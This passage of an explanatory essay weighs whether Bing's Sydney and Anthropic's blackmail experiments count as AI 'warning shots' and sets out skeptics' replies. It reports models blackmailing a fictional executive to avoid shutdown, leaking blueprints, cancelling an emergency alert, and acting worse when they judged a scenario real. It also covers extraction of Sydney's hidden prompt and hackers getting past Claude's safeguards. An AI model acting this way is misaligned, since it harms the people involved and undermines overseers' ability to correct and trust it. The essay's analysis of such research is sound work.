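# How accelerationists and AI-risk skeptics answer claims that AI has already fired warning shots

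## What is an AI warning shot, and did Bing's Sydney chatbot count as one?

In debates about AI safety, a warning shot is an event that does limited or no harm but that some observers think reveals a much larger danger, clearly enough to justify action. That danger is usually catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user and causes disaster on the scale of a society or of humanity. People have applied the label "warning shot" to many episodes of AI misbehavior, from Microsoft's Sydney chatbot in February 2023 to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents (models that take actions with software tools over many steps).

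People use the term "warning shot" loosely. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces its use in this field to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. According to the same page, some people count any AI-caused event that raises concern, while others require something like mass death. The definition in EA Forum's *Warning shot* requires a global catastrophe, which would rule out Sydney. People who bring up Sydney are using the looser sense.

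People who call an event a warning shot usually mean both that it makes a larger danger more likely than it seemed before and that it moved people to act. Either claim can be true without the other, and the skeptics dispute the first. AISafety.info offers the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which it says turned American opinion on nuclear power "for better or worse". The accident would have turned opinion even if it had provided little evidence about how dangerous reactors are.

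### The people who reject the reading

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and think slowing it is the greater danger. AI-risk skeptics doubt that AI itself poses a catastrophic risk, whatever they think about the speed of development. Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser, is both. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, sides with the accelerationists and became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025.

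Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when Sydney appeared. He left Meta at the end of 2025, though some 2026 reports still place him there, and now runs AMI Labs, which is trying to build a different kind of AI from today's language models. He is skeptical of AI risk and opposes slowing AI development, and his company stands to gain if language models prove as limited as he says.

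Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, who joined him as a student, are skeptics but not accelerationists. They became known for criticizing inflated claims about AI, and later wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology". The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023) describes their list of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism. Near the top was the use of cute robot pictures, which they said wrongly implied that AI could act as an agent in the real world. That objection has held up poorly now that companies sell AI agents.

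### What Sydney did

In February 2023 Microsoft gave early users access to a chat mode in its Bing search engine that ran on a model from its partner OpenAI. "Sydney" was the chatbot's code name in its hidden instructions, which users soon extracted. One of them, the Munich student Marvin von Hagen, posted the instructions on Twitter. On February 14 he posted the chatbot's response, in which it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and said its rules mattered more than not harming him.

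Simon Willison, a programmer who collected early cases on his blog, described another user who asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot said the film was not out yet and would be released in December 2022, then confirmed that the current date was February 12, 2023. VentureBeat's *No, I didn’t test the new Bing AI chatbot last week* recounts that the chatbot declared its love for the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose during a long conversation. Roose couldn't sleep afterward, according to GeekWire.

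Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, spent about two hours drawing out the Sydney persona. When he asked what it would do if von Hagen harmed it, the chatbot said it would not seek revenge, because that would break its rules. Two questions later, Thompson told it to pretend the rules did not apply. It wrote several paragraphs on how it might take revenge, but the text vanished before he could save it. He later got the chatbot to invent an opposite AI called "Venom" and describe what Venom might do to another user. Thompson did not think Sydney was sentient, but he called the exchange the most surprising computer experience of his life.

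Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, attributed the chatbot's problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft said that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to reflect the user's tone, an explanation reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. The company then limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 turns per day. It soon raised the conversation limit to 15 turns, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports, which was the length Microsoft had originally linked to the problems.

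Length can't be the whole explanation, because the revenge answer came at the sixth question in the exchange Thompson printed. The second cause fits better, since Thompson had just asked for such an answer.

### What the skeptics said about it

Within days, Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why*, which called Microsoft's release of the chatbot "irresponsible". They said that the chatbot's habit of professing goals and desires had no use in a search engine, and that Microsoft could have removed it with reinforcement learning (further training that rewards wanted behavior). They worried that a misbehaving chatbot could disturb people or talk them into real harm, and that treating it as a person would make both worse. They conceded, though, that thinking of Bing as a moody person was a practical way to avoid setting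 it off. They saw a fault that hurt people, but no sign that the chatbot had plans.

Andreessen addressed Sydney in Stratechery's June 2023 *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, but only because Thompson raised it. When Thompson asked what finding would change his view, Andreessen asked in return whether today's systems were seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth. Thompson mentioned his encounter with Sydney. Andreessen laughed, asked how it was going, and moved on to a meme in which a human answers a monstrous AI with "Write this email". In August 2024 he posted "FREE SYDNEY", which Gwern quotes in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* as an example of how the episode turned into a joke.

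A search found no comment by LeCun on Sydney itself, and it is unclear whether Sacks commented at the time. Shortly before the Sydney episode, in a January 22, 2023 post reproduced by Digital Trends, LeCun complained that language models still made things up and that training on human feedback "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes" without fixing the problem. His complaint is in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that such training would have fixed Bing, although he was writing about false statements and they were writing about tone.

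### When misbehavior is evidence

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who takes the danger seriously, argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is always a conclusion about the event rather than an observation. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so an onlooker can always call it a minor bug that someone has since patched. People who promise to worry once there is a warning shot are therefore only promising to worry once something convinces them.

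There is a way out of the circle, which is to ask how strongly each explanation predicted the event. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that AI systems are heading for catastrophe. Picture 1,000 possible worlds, 50 of them dangerous and 950 merely full of unreliable software. Now a chatbot threatens a user. If that happens in 60% of the worlds of both kinds, it happens in 30 dangerous ones and 570 others, and 30 out of 600 is still 5%. The threat was vivid and it taught nobody anything. If it happens in 60% of the dangerous worlds but only 20% of the others, the counts are 30 and 190, and the figure rises to 30 out of 220, or about 14%. In odds:

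$$\frac{1}{19}\times 3=\frac{3}{19}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{3}{22}\approx 14\%$$

The numbers are invented and only illustrate the rule. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio, here 3, between how likely the event would be if AI were dangerous and how likely it would be if AI were merely unreliable. Ten cases of the same bug do not justify multiplying by that ratio ten times, because after the first case the others were to be expected.

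The ratio for Sydney depends on which danger one means. If the danger is a machine with hostile aims of its own, the ratio looks close to 1, because a model that was trained on the internet's stories about resentful AIs and mirrors its user's tone will produce resentful-AI dialogue when people push it that way. An analysis in the AI Incident Database compares Roose's conversation to improvised theater, in which actors accept a partner's premise and build on it.

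If the danger is that companies will release systems whose behavior they cannot steer, Sydney counts for more. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a thread on Microsoft's own support forum from November 23, 2022, more than two months before the public preview, in which a user in India complained that a Bing chat mode was rude and argumentative in the same way. A careful company would probably have caught the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor, who used the word "irresponsible," agree on this point with the people who were alarmed. The two sides disagree over whether such carelessness scales up to catastrophe, which Sydney can't settle.

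Gwern adds that Sydney-like personas kept appearing in later models, most strikingly in the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not been tuned to act as a polite assistant. He takes this to show that patches had not fixed the underlying problem. But he also explains that the later models were trained on text about Sydney, which is an ordinary mechanism. The recurrence is therefore good evidence that fixing one product does not fix the next, but weak evidence about motives.

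Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up, *AI #1*, reported that Sydney alarmed people whom earlier arguments had not. The only concrete change that followed directly was the turn limit, which Microsoft then relaxed. Much worse events might not move committed skeptics far. The LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which skeptics raised their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25% when they considered a run of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. That implies a ratio of about 2.5, slightly less than the made-up 3 above.

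### Andreessen: a machine that is not alive cannot want anything

Some skeptics would refuse the exercise at its first step, because they put the starting figure at or near zero, and no ratio can lift a zero. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it credits a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have. His argument, filled out from the interview with Thompson, goes like this:

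1. The drive to fight and dominate comes from billions of years of evolution, in which living things competed to survive.
2. AI has no such history. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.
3. So AI has no wants or goals of its own, any more than a toaster does.
4. What wants nothing cannot decide to kill anyone.

In a reply on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained mainly that none of this engages with misalignment. He pointed out that Chernobyl melted down even though its engineers didn't want it to and the reactor had no wants. The fact that people built something, he argued, doesn't show that it will do what they intended. One of Patel's readers disputed the third premise, arguing that training pushes a model toward an objective but the model can pick up other goals along the way. Another reader defended Andreessen, saying that imagining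 a program that escapes control is no evidence that anyone can build one.

I think most readers would agree that Patel has the stronger argument once "want" is clearly defined. A chess program is not alive and feels no desire to win, but it still chooses moves that help it win. The worry about misalignment depends only on behavior that steers toward an outcome, whereas premise 1 is about where animal feelings come from. Andreessen's argument does refute the idea that Sydney was angry, but it leaves open whether a more capable system might act against its makers' intent.

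Andreessen also argues against the old thought experiment of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. He told Stratechery that a system clever enough to beat every safeguard would not be stupid enough to care only about paperclips, and that chatbots can already reason well about morality. Sydney is a small counterexample to the last point, because it explained to Thompson why revenge would be wrong and then wrote out the revenge. Thompson made a neater objection during the interview, that Andreessen believes in great intelligence without any will and so already accepts that intelligence and motives can exist separately.

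Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is fair, and people who warn of catastrophe often answer it badly, but his own test is no better. Asked what would change his mind, he suggested an AI that builds its own chip plants, or one that hires a hitman to kill him. Either would come rather late to serve as a warning. More recently his emphasis has shifted. According to the summary in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers both overrate the pace of change because the world's eight billion people are messy. Evidence can bear on that claim about speed.

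### LeCun: language models are too limited to take control

LeCun's case does not depend on what is alive. He set it out in Seoul on October 12, 2026, in answer to calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to pace AI development. The Korean report is by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. AI taking over the world is science fiction, LeCun said, and current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

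1. Controlling people would take an understanding of the real world and an ability to predict what happens next in it.
2. Current AI lacks this. Outside mathematics and software development, it replays knowledge that humans have already accumulated.
3. AI improves gradually, field by field, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight.
4. Meanwhile developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets.

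The exception in the second premise has grown very large. Six days before LeCun spoke, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which computing tasks are hard even to approximate. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics that were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. In software, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude.

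None of this contradicts LeCun, who made the exception himself, but the exception is hard to dismiss because banks, power grids and laboratories run on software. An AI system that is very good at software could do a lot of damage without understanding how a cup falls off a table. That worry was behind the reaction to the 2026 break-ins. In LeCun's favor, proofs and programs are unusual because a computer can check them, which gives a model endless practice with reliable feedback. No such checker exists for running a country, so success in mathematics and programming may carry over to politics or war slowly or not at all, and the 2026 results do not show which.

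The fourth premise is the weakest, at least coming from him, because it requires fine-tuning to reliably prevent dangerous answers, and he said in 2023 that it could not do this for false ones. The third premise, that AI improves step by step, is a reason to expect warning shots and to examine each candidate closely, though he may not intend it that way. If progress is gradual, clumsy failures should come before competent ones, and there will be something to learn from them. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay by someone who does fear catastrophe, likewise says that early safety arguments assumed disaster would arrive without notice, and that this assumption now looks weaker.

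## Do laboratory tests in which AI models blackmail people show a real danger?

If clumsy failures come before competent ones, researchers can look for the clumsy ones with laboratory demonstrations, which put a model in an artificial situation to see whether it will misbehave. The most famous comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reported in 2025 that Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's longer follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, also covered other companies' models.

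### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic cast each model as "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a made-up company and could send messages without anyone's approval. Anthropic instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex learned from the inbox that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would shut Alex down that day and install a system that shared this outlook. Alex also learned from other emails that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair. In the original experiment, Claude wrote to the executive that his wife and the board would hear about the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

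The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. They also separated its ingredients. In one version Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities but worked better, which left only the threat of replacement. In another, Alex's job was safe, but its goal clashed with the company's, and a supposed rival that shared the goal asked for secret defense blueprints. Here are the results for half of the models:

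| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

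When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, once. In a variant that Anthropic itself called extremely contrived, Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and Claude Opus 4 cancelled the emergency alert in 65% of runs.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 107 of 500 runs it wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those. In the 324 runs where it wrote that it was in a test, the rate was 6.5%. The model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching, but the researchers did not assign the belief, so some other factor could have led it both to call the story real and to act it out. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behavior. The gap is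 still some evidence against the idea that Claude blackmailed people because it had recognized the test and was playing along.

Anthropic gave other substantial caveats. It knew of no such cases in real use and did not expect them to be common. Its tests forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real office would offer compromises. The tests also put the important facts right next to each other, which may have led the models to use the affair simply because it was there.

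These results are for 2025 models. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Later Claude models did not get this training and still scored zero. But the blackmail story had been widely reported online by then, so a new model could have learned about the test from its training text.

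### Did the researchers stage the result?

Sacks attacked the study on television in April 2026, while co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying that the researchers had to revise the prompt "over 200 times" and had left blackmail as "really the only logical result". In his view, the AI was following a form of instruction rather than scheming.

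The number probably comes from Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, who wrote that he had gone through "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reproduces his post. Neither Lynch nor the study gives an exact count, but the study confirms that the team kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

Sacks is therefore right that the researchers had to work to get this result, and people who leave that out mislead their audience. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) makes a fair objection to a documentary in which an AI safety researcher says that the model learned to blackmail "on its own". A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers (reposted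 in Willison, 2026). This supports Sacks's wider charge of fear-mongering.

Because the prompts were revised to produce blackmail, the 96% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone when given an inbox tuned for that purpose. It is almost no evidence of what the model would do with an ordinary inbox. But the team tuned the prompts on Claude, and the same text then led Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to blackmail too. A quirk of wording that happened to work on one company's model should not have carried over so well. Lynch overstated this when he said the prompts worked on every other frontier model, since Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed nobody until the researchers added to the prompt, and then did so 12% of the time.

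The claim that blackmail was the only logical move is partly right. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. But *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes Anthropic's safety document as saying that the model could also accept its replacement. That option was open in every run. Blackmail was the logical choice only for a system that put its goal or its survival above everything else, and the researchers were testing whether the models would act that way.

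"A form of instruction" describes some models well and others poorly. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs when it had a goal to protect and in none when it did not, which looks like obedience taken much too far. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs with no assigned goal. When it did have a goal, telling it not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered the rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high for a model that is only following instructions.

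A pseudonymous critic, nostalgebraist, who had called the study "deeply, offensively unserious work", rewrote the scenario to test how much its staging mattered. The new version made the characters more professional and the replacement a routine switch to a rival company's model. To the critic's surprise, Claude Opus 4 still often maneuvered to save itself, although it blackmailed in only 1 of 30 runs and accepted the replacement in about half. Nostalgebraist then removed a line telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In the version tested, the model did not try to save itself in any of 10 runs. Removing the same line from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

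So the staging mattered a great deal. But a more realistic scene needed little of it, which is worrying because a company could easily put a sentence like that into an agent's instructions without thinking about it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to nostalgebraist that the study was only meant to prove that there are situations in which models blackmail people. He added that Claude should not do so even in an unrealistic situation. This is a reasonable defense, but the claim is modest. Learning how likely the behavior is would require something like what *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes, which is measuring how long it takes people to get a model to do it. By that measure, "hundreds of prompts" would be a rough but fairly reassuring result.

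### Did the models only repeat what people had written?

In 2025 LeCun posted a mocking example of code made to print that it does not want to shut down. He is plainly right that a program can output that sentence without wanting anything. A model in Anthropic's tests wrote "Self-preservation is critical", but writing this did not show that it had a survival instinct.

The comparison fails because the models wrote the blackmail emails themselves, and stopped writing them when the researchers removed the threat and the conflict. LeCun's program prints a sentence that someone typed into it, whatever the circumstances.

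Anthropic has since moved partly toward LeCun's view. Palat, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, gives the popular version of its explanation, that the internet's stories about evil AI are to blame. Kutasov and colleagues also blame Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly ever showed the model using tools. They think that when the model was given an inbox and a crisis, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had absorbed, most likely from science fiction, about how AIs behave in such stories.

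They have some evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied less under another name. And when they trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because this training could reduce blackmail even if a lack of such material hadn't caused it.

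Even if this explanation is correct, the behavior is no less dangerous for the victim. The Next Web argues that the harm is the same whether or not the AI was playing a part, and an agent with a working email account sends real emails either way. But the cause does affect when and how often we should expect blackmail. A model that blackmails because the scene resembles a thriller should do so rarely, and only in such scenes, while a model with a settled aim of surviving would look for opportunities everywhere. By the ratio used earlier for Sydney, the tests barely favor the theory that AI has hostile aims of its own, but they do favor the theory that companies cannot yet foresee what their agents will do in unfamiliar situations.

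### Has anyone seen it outside the laboratory?

Sacks added in the same Fox Business interview that a year had passed without a single known example "of this behavior in the wild". He meant AI models blackmailing their users, the subject of the study. In that sense, his statement matches what Anthropic itself had said in 2025. It does not cover AI misbehavior in general, and the agent break-ins of 2026 are relevant to that broader question.

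Two months before Sacks spoke, the Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) disputed a claimed real case of an AI bullying, though not blackmailing, a person. It argued that safety researchers have to find danger, much as doctoral students have to find a significant correlation to avoid wasting their work.

How much the absence of blackmail proves depends on how many chances the models had. In 2025 Lynch attributed it to restrictions on most agents, which could read email but not send it, needed a person's approval to act, or ran in a sandbox (a closed computing environment). Under those conditions, a year without blackmail shows that the restrictions worked, but it shows less about the models. Sacks's argument gets stronger as companies loosen the restrictions and no cases are reported. It will never be conclusive, because someone blackmailed over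 an affair has good reason to keep quiet.

### What the ape-language studies have to do with it

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks and takes them seriously, make a more careful version of the criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe thrilled her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results from his own chimp, Nim, but when he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. His results ended most of the funding for the field.

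Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. They say not every study has every fault. The complaint about anecdotes mostly doesn't apply to the blackmail tests, whose researchers ran each model 100 times per condition and published the code.

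The complaint about controls is partly right. Anthropic ran versions without the threat and the conflict, but not an everyday version of the same dilemma. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers there too, some of what looks like scheming may be a general difficulty with conflicting instructions. They also single out the blackmail scenario for ruling out every other way of reaching the goal, so that it shows what models can do but little about what they tend to do.

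The missing theory is a real gap, as the results for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 show. One model can send a blackmail email because it is too obedient and another can send the same email for a different reason, yet the word "misalignment" covers both. The criticism of the language is also fair. Anthropic wrote that models were "willing to intentionally take" harmful actions, while admitting that it could not be sure their written reasoning was genuine. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not predict what he will do offstage. The comparison is good for a chatbot but less reassuring for an agent, which may have no reliable way to tell a test from real use.

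The blackmail data count against one of the critics' arguments. Critics argue that a model capable of harm is less worrying than one inclined to it, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in more than a third of runs when Anthropic had told it what not to do.

### Can training remove the behavior?

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehavior across the blackmail test and two similar ones fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

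A less direct method worked just as well with a small fraction of the training text. The researchers trained the model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas, in ordinary chats with no inbox and no threat to the AI. This model also did better on a broader automated check for misbehavior. Training on imitations of the test had reduced misbehavior on the test without improving results on separate, broader checks. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

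Skeptics can fairly say that much of this supports them. Within a year Anthropic had found a plausible cause, tried several repairs and reduced the score to zero, as engineers would with an ordinary fault. Narayanan and Kapoor had said Microsoft could do roughly the same with Bing. People who worry about AI risk can point out that the obvious repair did little, and that a narrow one would have made the model look safe while leaving most of the problem in place.

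Kutasov and colleagues themselves warn that good behavior trained directly on a test "might not generalize well", and that developers cannot list and train on every situation in which a model might go wrong. A model trained on Anthropic's principles may have memorized them without absorbing them. A blackmail rate of zero in the test therefore does not guarantee good behavior in situations nobody has tested.

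But this difficulty also gives the skeptics' case some support. If Anthropic has to work this hard to give Claude one consistent good character on purpose, it is harder to believe that a consistent bad one has formed by accident and is hidden by the good behavior. Uneven training suggests a danger of scattered harmful acts that occur in unusual situations and are hard to predict.

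## Are warnings about AI hype that serves the companies giving them?

Anthropic ran the blackmail tests and also sells Claude, so many people are suspicious of its warnings and tend to call them "hype". They may mean that a warning exaggerates what a system can do, helps to sell the system, or invites rules that would hurt the company's competitors. These charges need different evidence, and only the first implies that the warning is false. An accurate warning can still be good advertising, and a company can use a real danger to lobby for rules that suit it.

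### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's 2023 essay borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" got rich selling it illegally. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who truly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the 2010 banking reform, after which the "too big to fail" banks grew much larger, though this doesn't show that the reform made them grow.

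In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) covered, he said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which an AI business would need many lawyers. A month earlier, LeCun had made a similar charge against companies that backed a licensing agency for very large models. He thought they wanted to suppress competition from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify (Fortune, 2023).

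The story of the Baptists and bootleggers explains who gains from a rule but not whether the danger is real. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, and alcohol really did damage people's health. Andreessen accepts this, writing that bootleggers exploit reformers "even when the Baptists are right" and that attacking people's motives is no substitute for judging their arguments. But he then attacks the motives of AI safety experts, saying they are "paid to be doomers".

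In October 2025, Sacks replied to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to favor established companies over their competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

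Looking at which companies the rules burden is a good way to test Sacks's charge. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. That covers Anthropic and spares nearly every startup, so the law would be poorly suited to crushing them. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic's warnings led to rules that made open models hard to release, as LeCun feared.

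### The cyberattack of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. LeCun answered that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

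LeCun had some reason to distrust the report. Anthropic was the main source for how much of the attack the AI had done by itself, and a high figure made Claude look impressive. But the report also showed that hackers had got past Claude's safeguards, which could put off cautious customers.

His explanation of the motive fits less well. Claude is a closed model that Anthropic controls, so a lobbyist who wanted a scandal about open models would have looked for a different incident. Anthropic could still use this one indirectly against open models by arguing, correctly and conveniently for itself, that a company can cut off a hacker who uses its service but not one who has downloaded the model.

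### Was Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous as Anthropic said?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims, because more than 99% of the flaws the model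 had found were still unrepaired and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Anthropic published coded fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had them.

Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun as writing "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was replying to a post in which the security company Aisle said that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

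In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the faulty code, and asked other models whether it was safe. All eight models spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives an attacker complete control of a machine. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. That flaw depends on what happens when a counter gets too large and wraps around. The models often got hints, such as advice to consider wraparound.

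Testing models on small pieces of code skipped most of the search. Anthropic had started Mythos Preview on whole programs, and its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. Fort replies that the test is fair because a well-designed system, of the kind Aisle sells, narrows the search before a model looks at the code.

After a reader challenged him, Fort ran a follow-up with more damaging results. He showed the models the FreeBSD code again, after its developers had repaired it. Three models that had flagged the broken code in all three runs also flagged the repaired code in all three. An alarm from one of them therefore has a ratio of exactly 1, by the measure used earlier for Sydney, so it is no evidence that the code is broken. Only one model got both versions right every time.

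Fort published this result himself and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". He complained that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive Mythos's abilities were. LeCun used the comparison to support a much stronger claim than Fort's.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw, with eight attempts per model. No model fully explained either flaw in any attempt. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function, and all three of the leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. Vidoc Security, however, says that public models could reproduce several of the Mythos findings "or at least get meaningful traction" on them, though "meaningful traction" is a vague standard. Both companies, like Aisle, sell security products.

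Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more useful because it separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

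Results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, support the skeptics. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Aisle found six of the 18 flaws that the curl project had recently disclosed as of late June, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

Anthropic probably exaggerated how far ahead Mythos was at finding flaws, but its claim about exploits, which turn a flaw into a break-in, holds up well. LeCun's charge of "BS" is wrong about the exploits. How much damage they could do is less clear. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that outside testers found Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly defended system without help once it had a way in, but they could not say whether it would beat a well-defended one.

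### Will it turn out like fuzzing?

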